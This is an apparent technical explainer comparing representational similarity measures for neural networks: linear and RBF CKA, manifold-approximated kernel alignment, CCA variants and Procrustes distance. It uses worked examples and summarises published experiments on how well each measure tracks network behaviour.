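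$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(\mathbf u_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i^2\big)\big(\sum_j\mu_j^2\big)}}.$$

The squared inner product is 1 if the inputs have the same relative positions along both directions (possibly in reverse) and 0 if their positions along the two directions are uncorrelated. CKA weights each squared inner product by the product of the variances along the two directions.

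In the example, both layers have the directions $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$. Their eigenvalues are 16 and 4 in $X$, and 4 and 16 in $Y$. The numerator is 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128. If the eigenvalues had matched, the numerator would have been 16² + 4² = 272 and the score would have been 1. The score is 0.47 only because the relative strength of the directions differs between the layers.

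Because CKA multiplies variances, directions with low variance have very little influence on it. The second column of $X$ holds a fifth of the variance. Deleting it makes input 1 identical to input 2, and input 3 identical to input 4, but the CKA between the original and what remains is still $16/\sqrt{272}$, or 0.97.

Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 neurons, the networks shared only about 10 directions, roughly one for each category. These were mostly the strongest directions.

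### Why linear CKA ignores rotations but not stretches

Multiplying $X$ by a rotation or reflection $Q$ leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, because $XQ(XQ)^{\mathsf T}=XQQ^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}=XX^{\mathsf T}$. If the rectangle turns by 45 degrees, input 1 moves from (2, 1) to (0.71, 2.12) and every activation changes, but CKA with the original stays at 1. Other linear transformations can lower CKA. Halving the first column of $X$ and doubling the second gives $Y$, and the linear CKA between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.47. CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, so its similarity score for $X$ and $Y$ is still 1.

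Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation or reflection, so a measure that ignores rotations and reflections also ignores neuron order. Second, if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian values, rotating a layer's activations by a fixed amount doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs, whereas stretching them generally does.

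In the four-input example, stretching changes what a linear output learns first. Suppose the output learns to predict a target from $X$ by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.05$, this factor is 0.2 for the first direction and 0.8 for the second, so after five steps 0.03% of the error remains along the first and 33% along the second. With $Y$, the figures are reversed. An output trained on $X$ therefore first learns to separate inputs 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, while one trained on $Y$ first learns to separate 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, and the two give different predictions if training stops early.

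*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each neuron's activations, is an invertible linear change that alters a network's behaviour. It questions whether a measure should ignore such changes.

Still, linear CKA can register a difference that has no effect on the outputs. Rescaling a ReLU neuron and compensating in the next layer changes the weights but not the network's function, yet it can lower the score by changing the relative strength of the directions in the activations. A measure unaffected by rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual neurons would also be unaffected by every other invertible linear change, since any such change is a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling along each axis, then another rotation or reflection.

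Because linear CKA ignores rotations, it can't detect whether individual neurons match across two networks. This is a limitation because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a role that rotated axes lack. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that the neurons in a layer match one to one, apart from scale, if the two networks' representations agree up to a linear map and a constant at that layer and the next, and the task makes real use of every neuron in the first of these layers. Trained networks almost never agree exactly, so the paper also derives an approximate version. Both versions require agreement at two adjacent layers, so a high CKA score at one layer doesn't establish that the neurons match.

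### The 2019 layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested linear CKA on ten convolutional networks (a type commonly used for images) with the same 10-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They compared only the nine layers before the output layer, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

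Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on ten English-to-German translation networks that used the Transformer architecture, as current language models do. They recorded each network's activations for 75,804 tokens at four points in each sublayer of the encoder. The encoder had 12 sublayers, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

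| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer: after normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
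| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. Linear regression measures how well linear combinations of one layer's neurons predict the other layer's activations.

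On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly, while projection-weighted CCA did no better than guessing. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the final division, matched only 22.2% of layers correctly. Without that division, a layer with large activations can score high against almost any other layer.

The gap did not hold on the Transformers, where every measure did much better than chance and projection-weighted CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Even so, these results partly support the argument for taking relative scale into account. Between the first and second points, the network multiplies each neuron's activations by a learned factor. This scaling doesn't affect CCA, so its accuracy stayed the same. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, evidently because the learned factors helped to identify the layer.

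The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is plausible for identical architectures. It also checks only whether the matching layer gets the highest score. Linear CKA would pass if matching layers scored 0.6 and all others 0.5, so the test doesn't establish how high a score must be for two layers to count as similar.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A linear CKA of 0.9 means that the angle between two layers' centred Gram matrices is about 26 degrees, not that the layers share 90% of their features. If each layer has only one neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons, so 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 or −0.95.

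Two networks can also each score 0.9 against a third but score as low as 0.62 against each other, because the angle between them can be as large as 52 degrees.

A score this high shows that the two layers arrange the inputs in broadly the same way at large scale, apart from rotation, reflection and overall size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes this as agreement in "global second-order geometry", meaning that pairs of inputs with a high dot product in one layer also tend to have one in the other. The score applies only to the probe inputs, and it can be too high when there are few of them.

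Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the score in terms of what a linear readout could extract from each layer. They assign each input a target number and choose readout weights that bring the output close to the target while keeping the weights small. The readout from $X$ is then proportional to $XX^{\mathsf T}\mathbf z$, where $\mathbf z$ is the list of targets. They prove that the agreement between two layers' readouts, averaged over random targets and normalised, equals linear CKA.

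For the target (1, 0, 0, −1) in the four-input example, the readouts are proportional to (10, 6, −6, −10) from $X$ and (10, −6, 6, −10) from $Y$. The cosine between them is 0.47, which happens to equal the CKA score. For the target (1, 1, −1, −1), both readouts are multiples of the target. Readouts from two layers with a CKA score of 0.47 can therefore agree perfectly on the task of interest.

For this reason, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA only to describe global geometry and warns against treating it as a direct measure of whether two models can do the same tasks. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that high CKA between successive layers doesn't prove that the later layer merely copies the earlier one.

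High CKA scores sometimes agree with independent evidence. In a convolutional network that Kornblith and colleagues had made eight times deeper, more than half the layers scored as very similar to the last layer. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer, the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added little.

In other cases they are misleading. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images with one that had memorised random labels and one with no training. The networks' early layers had relatively high CKA scores, but the image patterns they responded to and their usefulness to a simple classifier differed drastically. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained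 networks, so this result may depend on the architecture.

Low scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues took a trained network's activations on 10,000 images and shifted all the images in one category, without crossing the boundaries that separated the categories. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image far enough also made the score drop sharply. In the spectral form, this happens because the moved image creates a new direction with enormous variance that almost nothing in the original activations matches.

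Irrelevant noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation with $k$ directions and a copy of it with many extra neurons that carry only strong random noise. It derives that, for $n$ inputs, CKA between the two falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ or less, which is 0.1 for 10 directions and 1,000 inputs.

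Uneven stretching also lowers the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that CKA can fall even when two representations rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, so that every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. For example, if one neuron's activations on four inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 7 and another's are 0, 1, 10 and 100, the six distances have the same order in both, but linear CKA is 0.90.

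Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to reach chosen CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. They raised or lowered the scores between all its layers, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made a chart of the scores between layers look like a Christmas tree. They acknowledge that many applications may never involve the changes that distort CKA, but urge particular caution when researchers don't know how a model was trained, as can happen with models downloaded from the internet.

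## When does RBF CKA give a different answer from linear CKA?

RBF CKA uses the same formula as linear CKA but replaces dot products with a similarity that decreases as the distance between two inputs grows. The two scores can differ widely when this similarity decreases over less than the typical distance between inputs. The scores nearly coincide when it decreases slowly enough, and how slowly depends on how far the most distant inputs lie from the rest.

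### The kernel and its bandwidth

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, gives two inputs with activations $\mathbf x_i$ and $\mathbf x_j$ the similarity

$$k(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. RBF CKA fills both Gram matrices with these similarities and then proceeds as linear CKA does.

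RBF CKA also ignores rotations and reflections, but it ignores overall scale only if $\sigma$ grows in proportion to the activations. If $\sigma$ stays at 1 while every activation doubles, all the inputs become less similar to one another. Kornblith and colleagues therefore set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which grows in the same proportion as the activations. The table shows the similarity of two inputs at various distances under this rule.

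| Bandwidth ÷ median distance | Inputs at half the median distance | At the median distance | At twice the median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With a bandwidth of 0.2, only close neighbours have a similarity noticeably above 0, so the score depends on whether each input has the same neighbours in both networks. With a bandwidth of 2, distant pairs also contribute, so the score depends on the overall layout of the inputs.

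For a small example, take two layers with one neuron each and four probe inputs:

$$x=(0,1,2,3),\qquad y=(1,3,0,2).$$

Both neurons have the same four activations, but on different inputs. Centring gives (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5). The products of matching entries are 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 0, so linear CKA is 0. The median distance between activations is 1.5 in both layers. RBF CKA is 0.01 with a bandwidth of twice the median, 0.09 at the median and 0.88 at 0.4 times the median. The same two layers can therefore look unrelated or very similar under RBF CKA, depending on the bandwidth.

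### Wide bandwidths lead back to linear CKA

Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as $\sigma$ grows, with an error of order $1/\sigma^2$. The proof starts from the fact that $e^{-u}$ is close to $1-u$ when $u$ is small. For a large $\sigma$, each kernel value is therefore close to

$$1-\frac{\|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}
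=1-\frac{\|\mathbf x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\mathbf x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathbf x_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x_j}{\sigma^2},$$

with an error of order $1/\sigma^4$. The first term is the same for every pair, the second depends only on the row of the Gram matrix, and the third depends only on the column. Centring removes all three. What remains is the centred matrix of dot products, divided by $\sigma^2$, and CKA ignores that common factor. The leftover error is smaller than this matrix by a factor of about $\sigma^2$, so doubling a large bandwidth cuts the gap between the two scores to about a quarter.

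Without centring, the constant 1 would dominate both Gram matrices as $\sigma$ grew. Every entry would approach 1, and so would the score for any two networks. In Alvarez's example, two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one layer and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. Uncentred linear alignment between the layers is $3/\sqrt{14}$, about 0.80, while uncentred RBF alignment is exactly 1 at every bandwidth. Cortes and colleagues had argued for centring because it makes alignment a better guide to a kernel's accuracy. Alvarez's result shows that centring is also needed to guarantee that the linear and RBF scores converge.

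### Narrow bandwidths push every score towards 1

As $\sigma$ shrinks, the similarity between any two distinct points goes to 0, while the similarity of each point to itself stays at 1. If no two probe inputs have identical activations within a layer, both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$K\to I,\quad L\to I,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(HH)\,\mathrm{tr}(HH)}}=1.$$

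Here $H$ is the centring matrix. The score reaches 1 because each input resembles only itself in both networks, which is true of any two networks. This explains the score of 0.88 in the four-input example. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, the score for the same two layers rounds to 1.00.

The effect also appears in trained networks. Alvarez compared the first and third hidden layers of small networks that had learned to classify tic-tac-toe positions. With the bandwidth set to a sixteenth of the median distance, RBF CKA was on average about eight times as high as linear CKA. A high uncorrected score at a narrow bandwidth is therefore weak evidence that two networks give inputs the same neighbours.

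In principle, RBF CKA has an advantage over linear CKA. With an RBF kernel, an HSIC of zero implies independence, so with enough inputs RBF CKA can detect a curved relationship that leaves no linear correlation. This requires a bandwidth narrow enough to detect the curve but wide enough for inputs to have neighbours.

### Eccentricity limits the useful range

How wide is too wide depends on the data. Alvarez defines the eccentricity $\rho$ of two representations as the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance, taking whichever representation gives the higher value:

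$$\rho=\max\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{diam}(X)}{d_X},\;\frac{\mathrm{diam}(Y)}{d_Y}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance and $d$ is the median. Their ratio $\rho$ is 1 if all the distances are equal, and 2 in the four-input example, where the largest distance is 3 and the median is 1.5. If the bandwidth $\sigma$, measured in units of the median distance, is at least $\rho/2$, RBF and linear CKA differ by at most a constant times $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, with the same constant for all representations. Alvarez therefore recommends a bandwidth below $\rho$ when RBF CKA is meant to capture something that linear CKA does not.

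Alvarez tested this on 12 small data sets, with 50 training runs for each data set and network size, mostly comparing the two hidden layers of a network. The bandwidths ranged from 1/16 to 256 times the median distance. For bandwidths above $\rho$, the average gap between RBF and linear CKA never exceeded about 1.3% of the linear score. The bandwidth at which the gap began to shrink in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ had a correlation of 0.85 with $\rho$.

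Eccentricity limits the range of bandwidths where the scores can differ, but not the size of the difference. In the widest networks, $\rho$ was about 25 for the balloon data set and 2.4 for a set of DNA sequences. Balloon's value was high because eight of its 2,001 examples lay far from the rest. With the bandwidth set to four times the median distance, the scores still differed by 7% for balloon but only 0.1% for the DNA data. At a quarter of the median distance, they differed by 10% for balloon and 77% for the DNA data.

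The gap between RBF CKA and linear CKA can shrink as the bandwidth narrows. In networks with 128 neurons in the first hidden layer, the gap for the DNA data was about 11% with a bandwidth of half the median distance, 73% at a quarter and 7% at an eighth. This would happen if RBF CKA fell below linear CKA and then crossed it again while rising to 1. The two scores may therefore agree at a narrow bandwidth by coincidence.

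Distances between points tend to become more equal as the number of dimensions grows, so wide layers often have low eccentricity, and $\rho$ fell with width for most of the data sets. RBF CKA on a wide layer may differ little from linear CKA unless the bandwidth is close to the median distance or below it. A narrow bandwidth is also riskier on a wide layer, because if nearly all the distances are close to the median, a bandwidth of 0.2 leaves almost no input with a neighbour.

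### One distant input

Now add a fifth input to the small example, with an activation of 100 in both layers:

$$x=(0,1,2,3,100),\qquad y=(1,3,0,2,100).$$

Each layer now has an average of 21.2. After centring, the sum of squares is 7,766.8 in each layer, and the sum of the products of matching entries is 7,761.8. For single neurons, linear CKA is the squared correlation:

$$\left(\frac{7761.8}{7766.8}\right)^2\approx0.999.$$

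Adding one shared outlier raises linear CKA from 0 to almost 1, although the other four inputs are arranged as before. The outlier accounts for nearly all the variance, so it largely determines the score.

The ten distances in each layer are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 97, 98, 99 and 100, so the median is 2.5 and a bandwidth of 1 is 0.4 of the median. With this bandwidth, inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, and the fifth input has a similarity of practically 0 to all the others:

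$$K\approx\begin{pmatrix}1&.61&.14&.01&0\\.61&1&.61&.14&0\\.14&.61&1&.61&0\\.01&.14&.61&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
L\approx\begin{pmatrix}1&.14&.61&.61&0\\.14&1&.01&.61&0\\.61&.01&1&.14&0\\.61&.61&.14&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After centring, the products of the two matrices' matching entries add up to 2.08. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 3.40, so RBF CKA is 2.08/3.40, or about 0.61. Moving the fifth input from 100 to 1,000 would not change this, because its similarity to the others is already practically 0.

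RBF CKA limits the outlier's influence but does not remove it. With a bandwidth of 1, the score is 0.61 for all five inputs and 0.35 for the first four alone. The 1s on the diagonals of the kernel matrices also inflate the score, so 0.61 is not evidence that the layers are moderately similar. The average RBF score over all 120 ways of assigning the activations in $y$ to the five inputs is 0.73, which is higher than the score for the actual assignment.

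The next table shows how the scores change with the bandwidth.

| Bandwidth ÷ median distance | Four inputs ($\rho=2$) | Five inputs ($\rho=40$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.00 | 0.999 |

With five inputs, RBF CKA is high at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median because each input resembles almost nothing but itself in both layers. It is also high at twice the median, because the first four inputs then merge into one group and the fifth stands apart from it in both layers. The layers' disagreement about the first four inputs lowers the score much only between these bandwidths. RBF CKA also comes close to linear CKA long before the bandwidth reaches $\rho$, so eccentricity can greatly overstate the range of bandwidths in which the two differ.

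If the linear CKA is exactly 1, the distances in the two layers are proportional, so the RBF CKA is also 1 at any bandwidth set relative to the median distance. The example shows that a linear CKA of 0.999 doesn't guarantee a similarly high RBF CKA.

### Do the two kernels "give similar results"?

Kornblith and colleagues report that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used linear CKA by default. In their layer-matching test, the results were similar for some networks and bandwidths but not for others. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly, with the translation Transformers in the last four columns.

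| Kernel (bandwidth ÷ median) | Convolutional networks | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF, 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF, 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Linear | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

On the convolutional networks, bandwidths of 0.4 and 0.8 were as accurate as the linear kernel, and 0.2 was clearly less accurate. On the Transformers, a bandwidth of 0.4 beat the linear kernel at all four locations, by 24.5 percentage points at the last one. A bandwidth of 0.8 did better than 0.4 after the attention or feed-forward step, so no single bandwidth was best throughout. Two kernels can be equally accurate in this test and still give different CKA scores.

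Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They compared 64 vision models on 23 image data sets, using linear CKA and RBF CKA with bandwidths of 0.2 and 0.4. They averaged each pair of models' scores over all the data sets, and the averages from linear CKA were highly correlated with those from RBF CKA at a bandwidth of 0.2.

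The results differed more between kernels when measuring how well the scores on one data set predicted those on another. RBF CKA at a bandwidth of 0.4 followed linear CKA closely, but at 0.2 it followed much less closely. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that a bandwidth of 0.4 still captures part of the global layout, and they chose 0.2 as their local measure. With linear CKA, models trained on ImageNet-1k (1,000 image categories) had more consistent scores across data sets than models trained on ImageNet-21k (roughly 21,000 categories), but with RBF CKA at 0.2, the ImageNet-21k models had the more consistent scores. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that telling apart so many narrow categories requires fine detail, which affects local similarity most.

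Scores on ImageNet settled with about 10,000 images for linear CKA and for RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4, but RBF CKA with the narrower bandwidth of 0.2 needed 30,000. Even then, its scores varied slightly more between random subsets of images.

Ciernik and colleagues scaled the activations for every image to length 1, which may have made linear and RBF CKA agree more closely. After scaling, no two images' activations can be more than 2 apart, so a single image with very large activations can't dominate linear CKA the way the fifth input did in the small example. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about unscaled activations, such as those in the Transformer test.

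### Manifold-approximated kernel alignment

A single bandwidth can be too narrow for a sparse region of the data and too wide for a dense one. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), a measure that adjusts to each input's surroundings. A manifold is a curved surface on which the data lie, such as a rolled-up sheet of paper. Two points on neighbouring turns of the roll are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper, so only short distances are a reliable guide to the sheet's shape.

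MKA borrows its kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. For each input $i$, it keeps only the $k$ nearest neighbours and sets all other similarities to 0. The similarity to a neighbour $j$ is

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\delta_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\delta_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The scale $\tau_i$ plays the part of a bandwidth, but each input has its own, chosen so that every row of the matrix has the same total $s$. An isolated input therefore has neighbours too, and its row total is no larger or smaller than anyone else's. The only setting left to choose is $k$.

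MKA then subtracts each row's average, which is $s/n$ for $n$ inputs, and takes the cosine between the two matrices. Because the row totals are equal, the score simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}-s^2}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2-s^2\big)\big(\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2-s^2\big)}}.$$

Islam and colleagues first tested MKA on shapes whose relationship they knew. One test compared points along a spiral with the same points along an S-shaped curve. Both curves unroll into the same line, so a measure of local structure should give a high score. RBF CKA gave a low score with the bandwidth set to the median distance, but it detected the match with a narrower bandwidth, as did MKA. In another test, five concentric rings merged one by one, so each stage should have ranked as less similar to the original than the stage before. RBF CKA with the median bandwidth failed to rank the stages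 correctly, while MKA succeeded for every $k$ tested.

Islam and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, kCKA, which applies RBF CKA to nearest neighbours only, without equalising the rows. It ranked the rings correctly only when $k$ was small, which suggests that keeping only the neighbours is not enough to make a score insensitive to its settings. When they compared two random clouds of points with no correspondence between them, RBF CKA rose with the number of dimensions, while MKA stayed fairly steady.

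These tests favour measures of local structure by design, and Islam and colleagues found more mixed results on trained networks. They used ReSi, a benchmark of six tests, one of which checks whether a measure can separate models trained with different amounts of label corruption. MKA had the best average rank on vision models. RBF CKA clearly performed best on the language models BERT and ALBERT. On networks for graph data, MKA, kCKA and narrow-bandwidth RBF CKA performed about equally well.

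Islam and colleagues left linear CKA out of their main comparisons because, citing Alvarez's theorem, they considered RBF CKA a good proxy for it. But the theorem covers only the limit of wide bandwidths, and in several tests they set the bandwidth at the median distance. At that bandwidth, the two scores differed by about 43% in Alvarez's tic-tac-toe networks. The benchmark results therefore don't show how MKA compares with linear CKA. Islam and colleagues also note that kCKA did as well as MKA on the benchmark, and often better, so the advantage on vision models may come mainly from restricting the comparison to near neighbours.

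## Why do CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance disagree, and which tracks behaviour?

Linear CKA, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance disagree mainly because they give different weight to the directions in which a layer's activations vary least. CCA counts every direction equally, linear CKA almost ignores the low-variance ones, and Procrustes distance lies between them. Which measure tracks behaviour best varies from test to test, depending on how the networks differ and which behaviour the researcher measures.

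### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA first finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly over the probe inputs. It then looks for another pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. For centred representations $X$ and $Y$, the $i$-th canonical correlation is

$$\rho_i=\max_{\mathbf a_i,\,\mathbf b_i}\;\mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf a_i,\;Y\mathbf b_i),$$

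where $X\mathbf a_i$ and $Y\mathbf b_i$ must be uncorrelated with all the earlier sums. The simplest scores are the average of the $\rho_i$ and the average of their squares. If the narrower layer has $p_1$ neurons, Kornblith and colleagues show that the average square equals

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac1{p_1}\sum_{i,j}(\mathbf u_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf v_j)^2.$$

For layers of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation is the spectral form of linear CKA with every variance set to 1. It therefore gives a direction that holds half the variance the same weight as one that holds a millionth of it.

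Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\mathbf h_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x_j|.$$

Here $\mathbf h_i$ is $X\mathbf a_i$ scaled to length 1, and $\mathbf x_j$ holds the activations of neuron $j$ in $X$. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the activations in $X$. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score. PWCCA is also closely related to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and the correlations in the formula gives the share of the variance in $X$ that a linear prediction from $Y$ explains.

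### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Researchers usually centre both matrices and scale each to a Frobenius norm of 1 first. The squared distance is then

$$d^2=\min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=2-2\,\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. To see why, expand the square. The norms contribute 1 + 1, and the remaining term is $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^{\mathsf T}XQ)$. If $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, the best rotation is $Q=UV^{\mathsf T}$, which makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm of the scaled matrices runs from 0 to 1 and can serve as a similarity score.

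In the four-input example, $X^{\mathsf T}Y$ has singular values 8 and 8, and $X$ and $Y$ each have norm $\sqrt{20}$. Procrustes similarity adds the singular values and divides by the product of the norms, which gives 16/20, or 0.8, and a squared distance of 0.4. Linear CKA adds the squares of the singular values before normalising, which gives 0.47.

### How much a weak direction counts

The difference is easiest to see when two layers arrange the inputs along the same directions but with different strengths. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the standard deviations of the activations along direction $i$. Every canonical correlation is 1, and the other two scores are

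$$\text{Procrustes}=\frac{\sum_i s_it_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sum_i t_i^2}},\qquad
\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2t_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^4\,\sum_i t_i^4}}.$$

Suppose one direction has a hundredth of the variance of the strongest direction in both layers. CCA weights the two directions equally. PWCCA gives the weaker one about a tenth of the stronger one's weight, provided the two spread over the neurons in a similar way. Procrustes similarity gives it a hundredth, and linear CKA gives it a ten-thousandth.

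The next table applies the measures to two changes to the four-input example. One stretches $X$ into $Y$. The other deletes the weaker column of $X$, and the missing direction counts as a correlation of 0 in the CCA scores.

| Comparison | CCA (mean) | PWCCA | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ and its stretched version $Y$ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| $X$ and $X$ without its weaker direction | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

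The measures disagree even about which change is larger. CCA and PWCCA are unaffected by the stretch but fall sharply after the deletion, while CKA does nearly the opposite. Procrustes distance responds to both but, like CKA, changes more after the stretch, with a squared distance of 0.40 compared with 0.21 after the deletion.

### When CCA runs out of inputs

Every canonical correlation is 1 when there are too few inputs for the number of neurons, whatever the networks have learned, as happened in the example of the small network with three probe inputs.

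Kornblith and colleagues' general theorem follows from the fact that if $X$ and $Y$ both have rank $n$, the number of inputs, then $XA=Y$ for some invertible matrix $A$. A measure that is unaffected by invertible linear changes must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third representation $Z$. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to PWCCA, whose weights depend on the activations, but PWCCA still gives a score of 1 here because it averages canonical correlations that all equal 1.

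The problem also builds up gradually. For two unrelated layers, the expected mean squared correlation is about $p/(n-1)$, where $p$ is the number of neurons in the wider layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 500 neurons and 1,001 inputs, it is 0.5. Adding inputs lowers this value, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers of convolutional networks have more neurons than the training set has images.

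### Sensitivity and specificity

The formulas show why the scores differ but not which is more useful. Ding and colleagues treated the choice between them as a statistical testing problem. A good measure should be sensitive (it responds to changes that affect what a network can do) and specific (it doesn't respond to other changes).

They began with BERT, a family of language models that convert a sentence into activations rather than writing text. To test specificity, they took five pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random seed, and compared each layer of one model with every layer of both. They expected layer 7 of one model to be close to layer 7 of the other, but by PWCCA it was further from that layer than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance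 distinguished between layers only when they were four or five steps apart.

Ding and colleagues tested sensitivity by deleting a layer's principal components, the directions of its activations ranked by variance, starting with those of lowest variance. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the remaining components to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks trained with different random seeds. The table gives the results for the last layer, where the probe had 80% accuracy before any deletions and guessing would score 50%.

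| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

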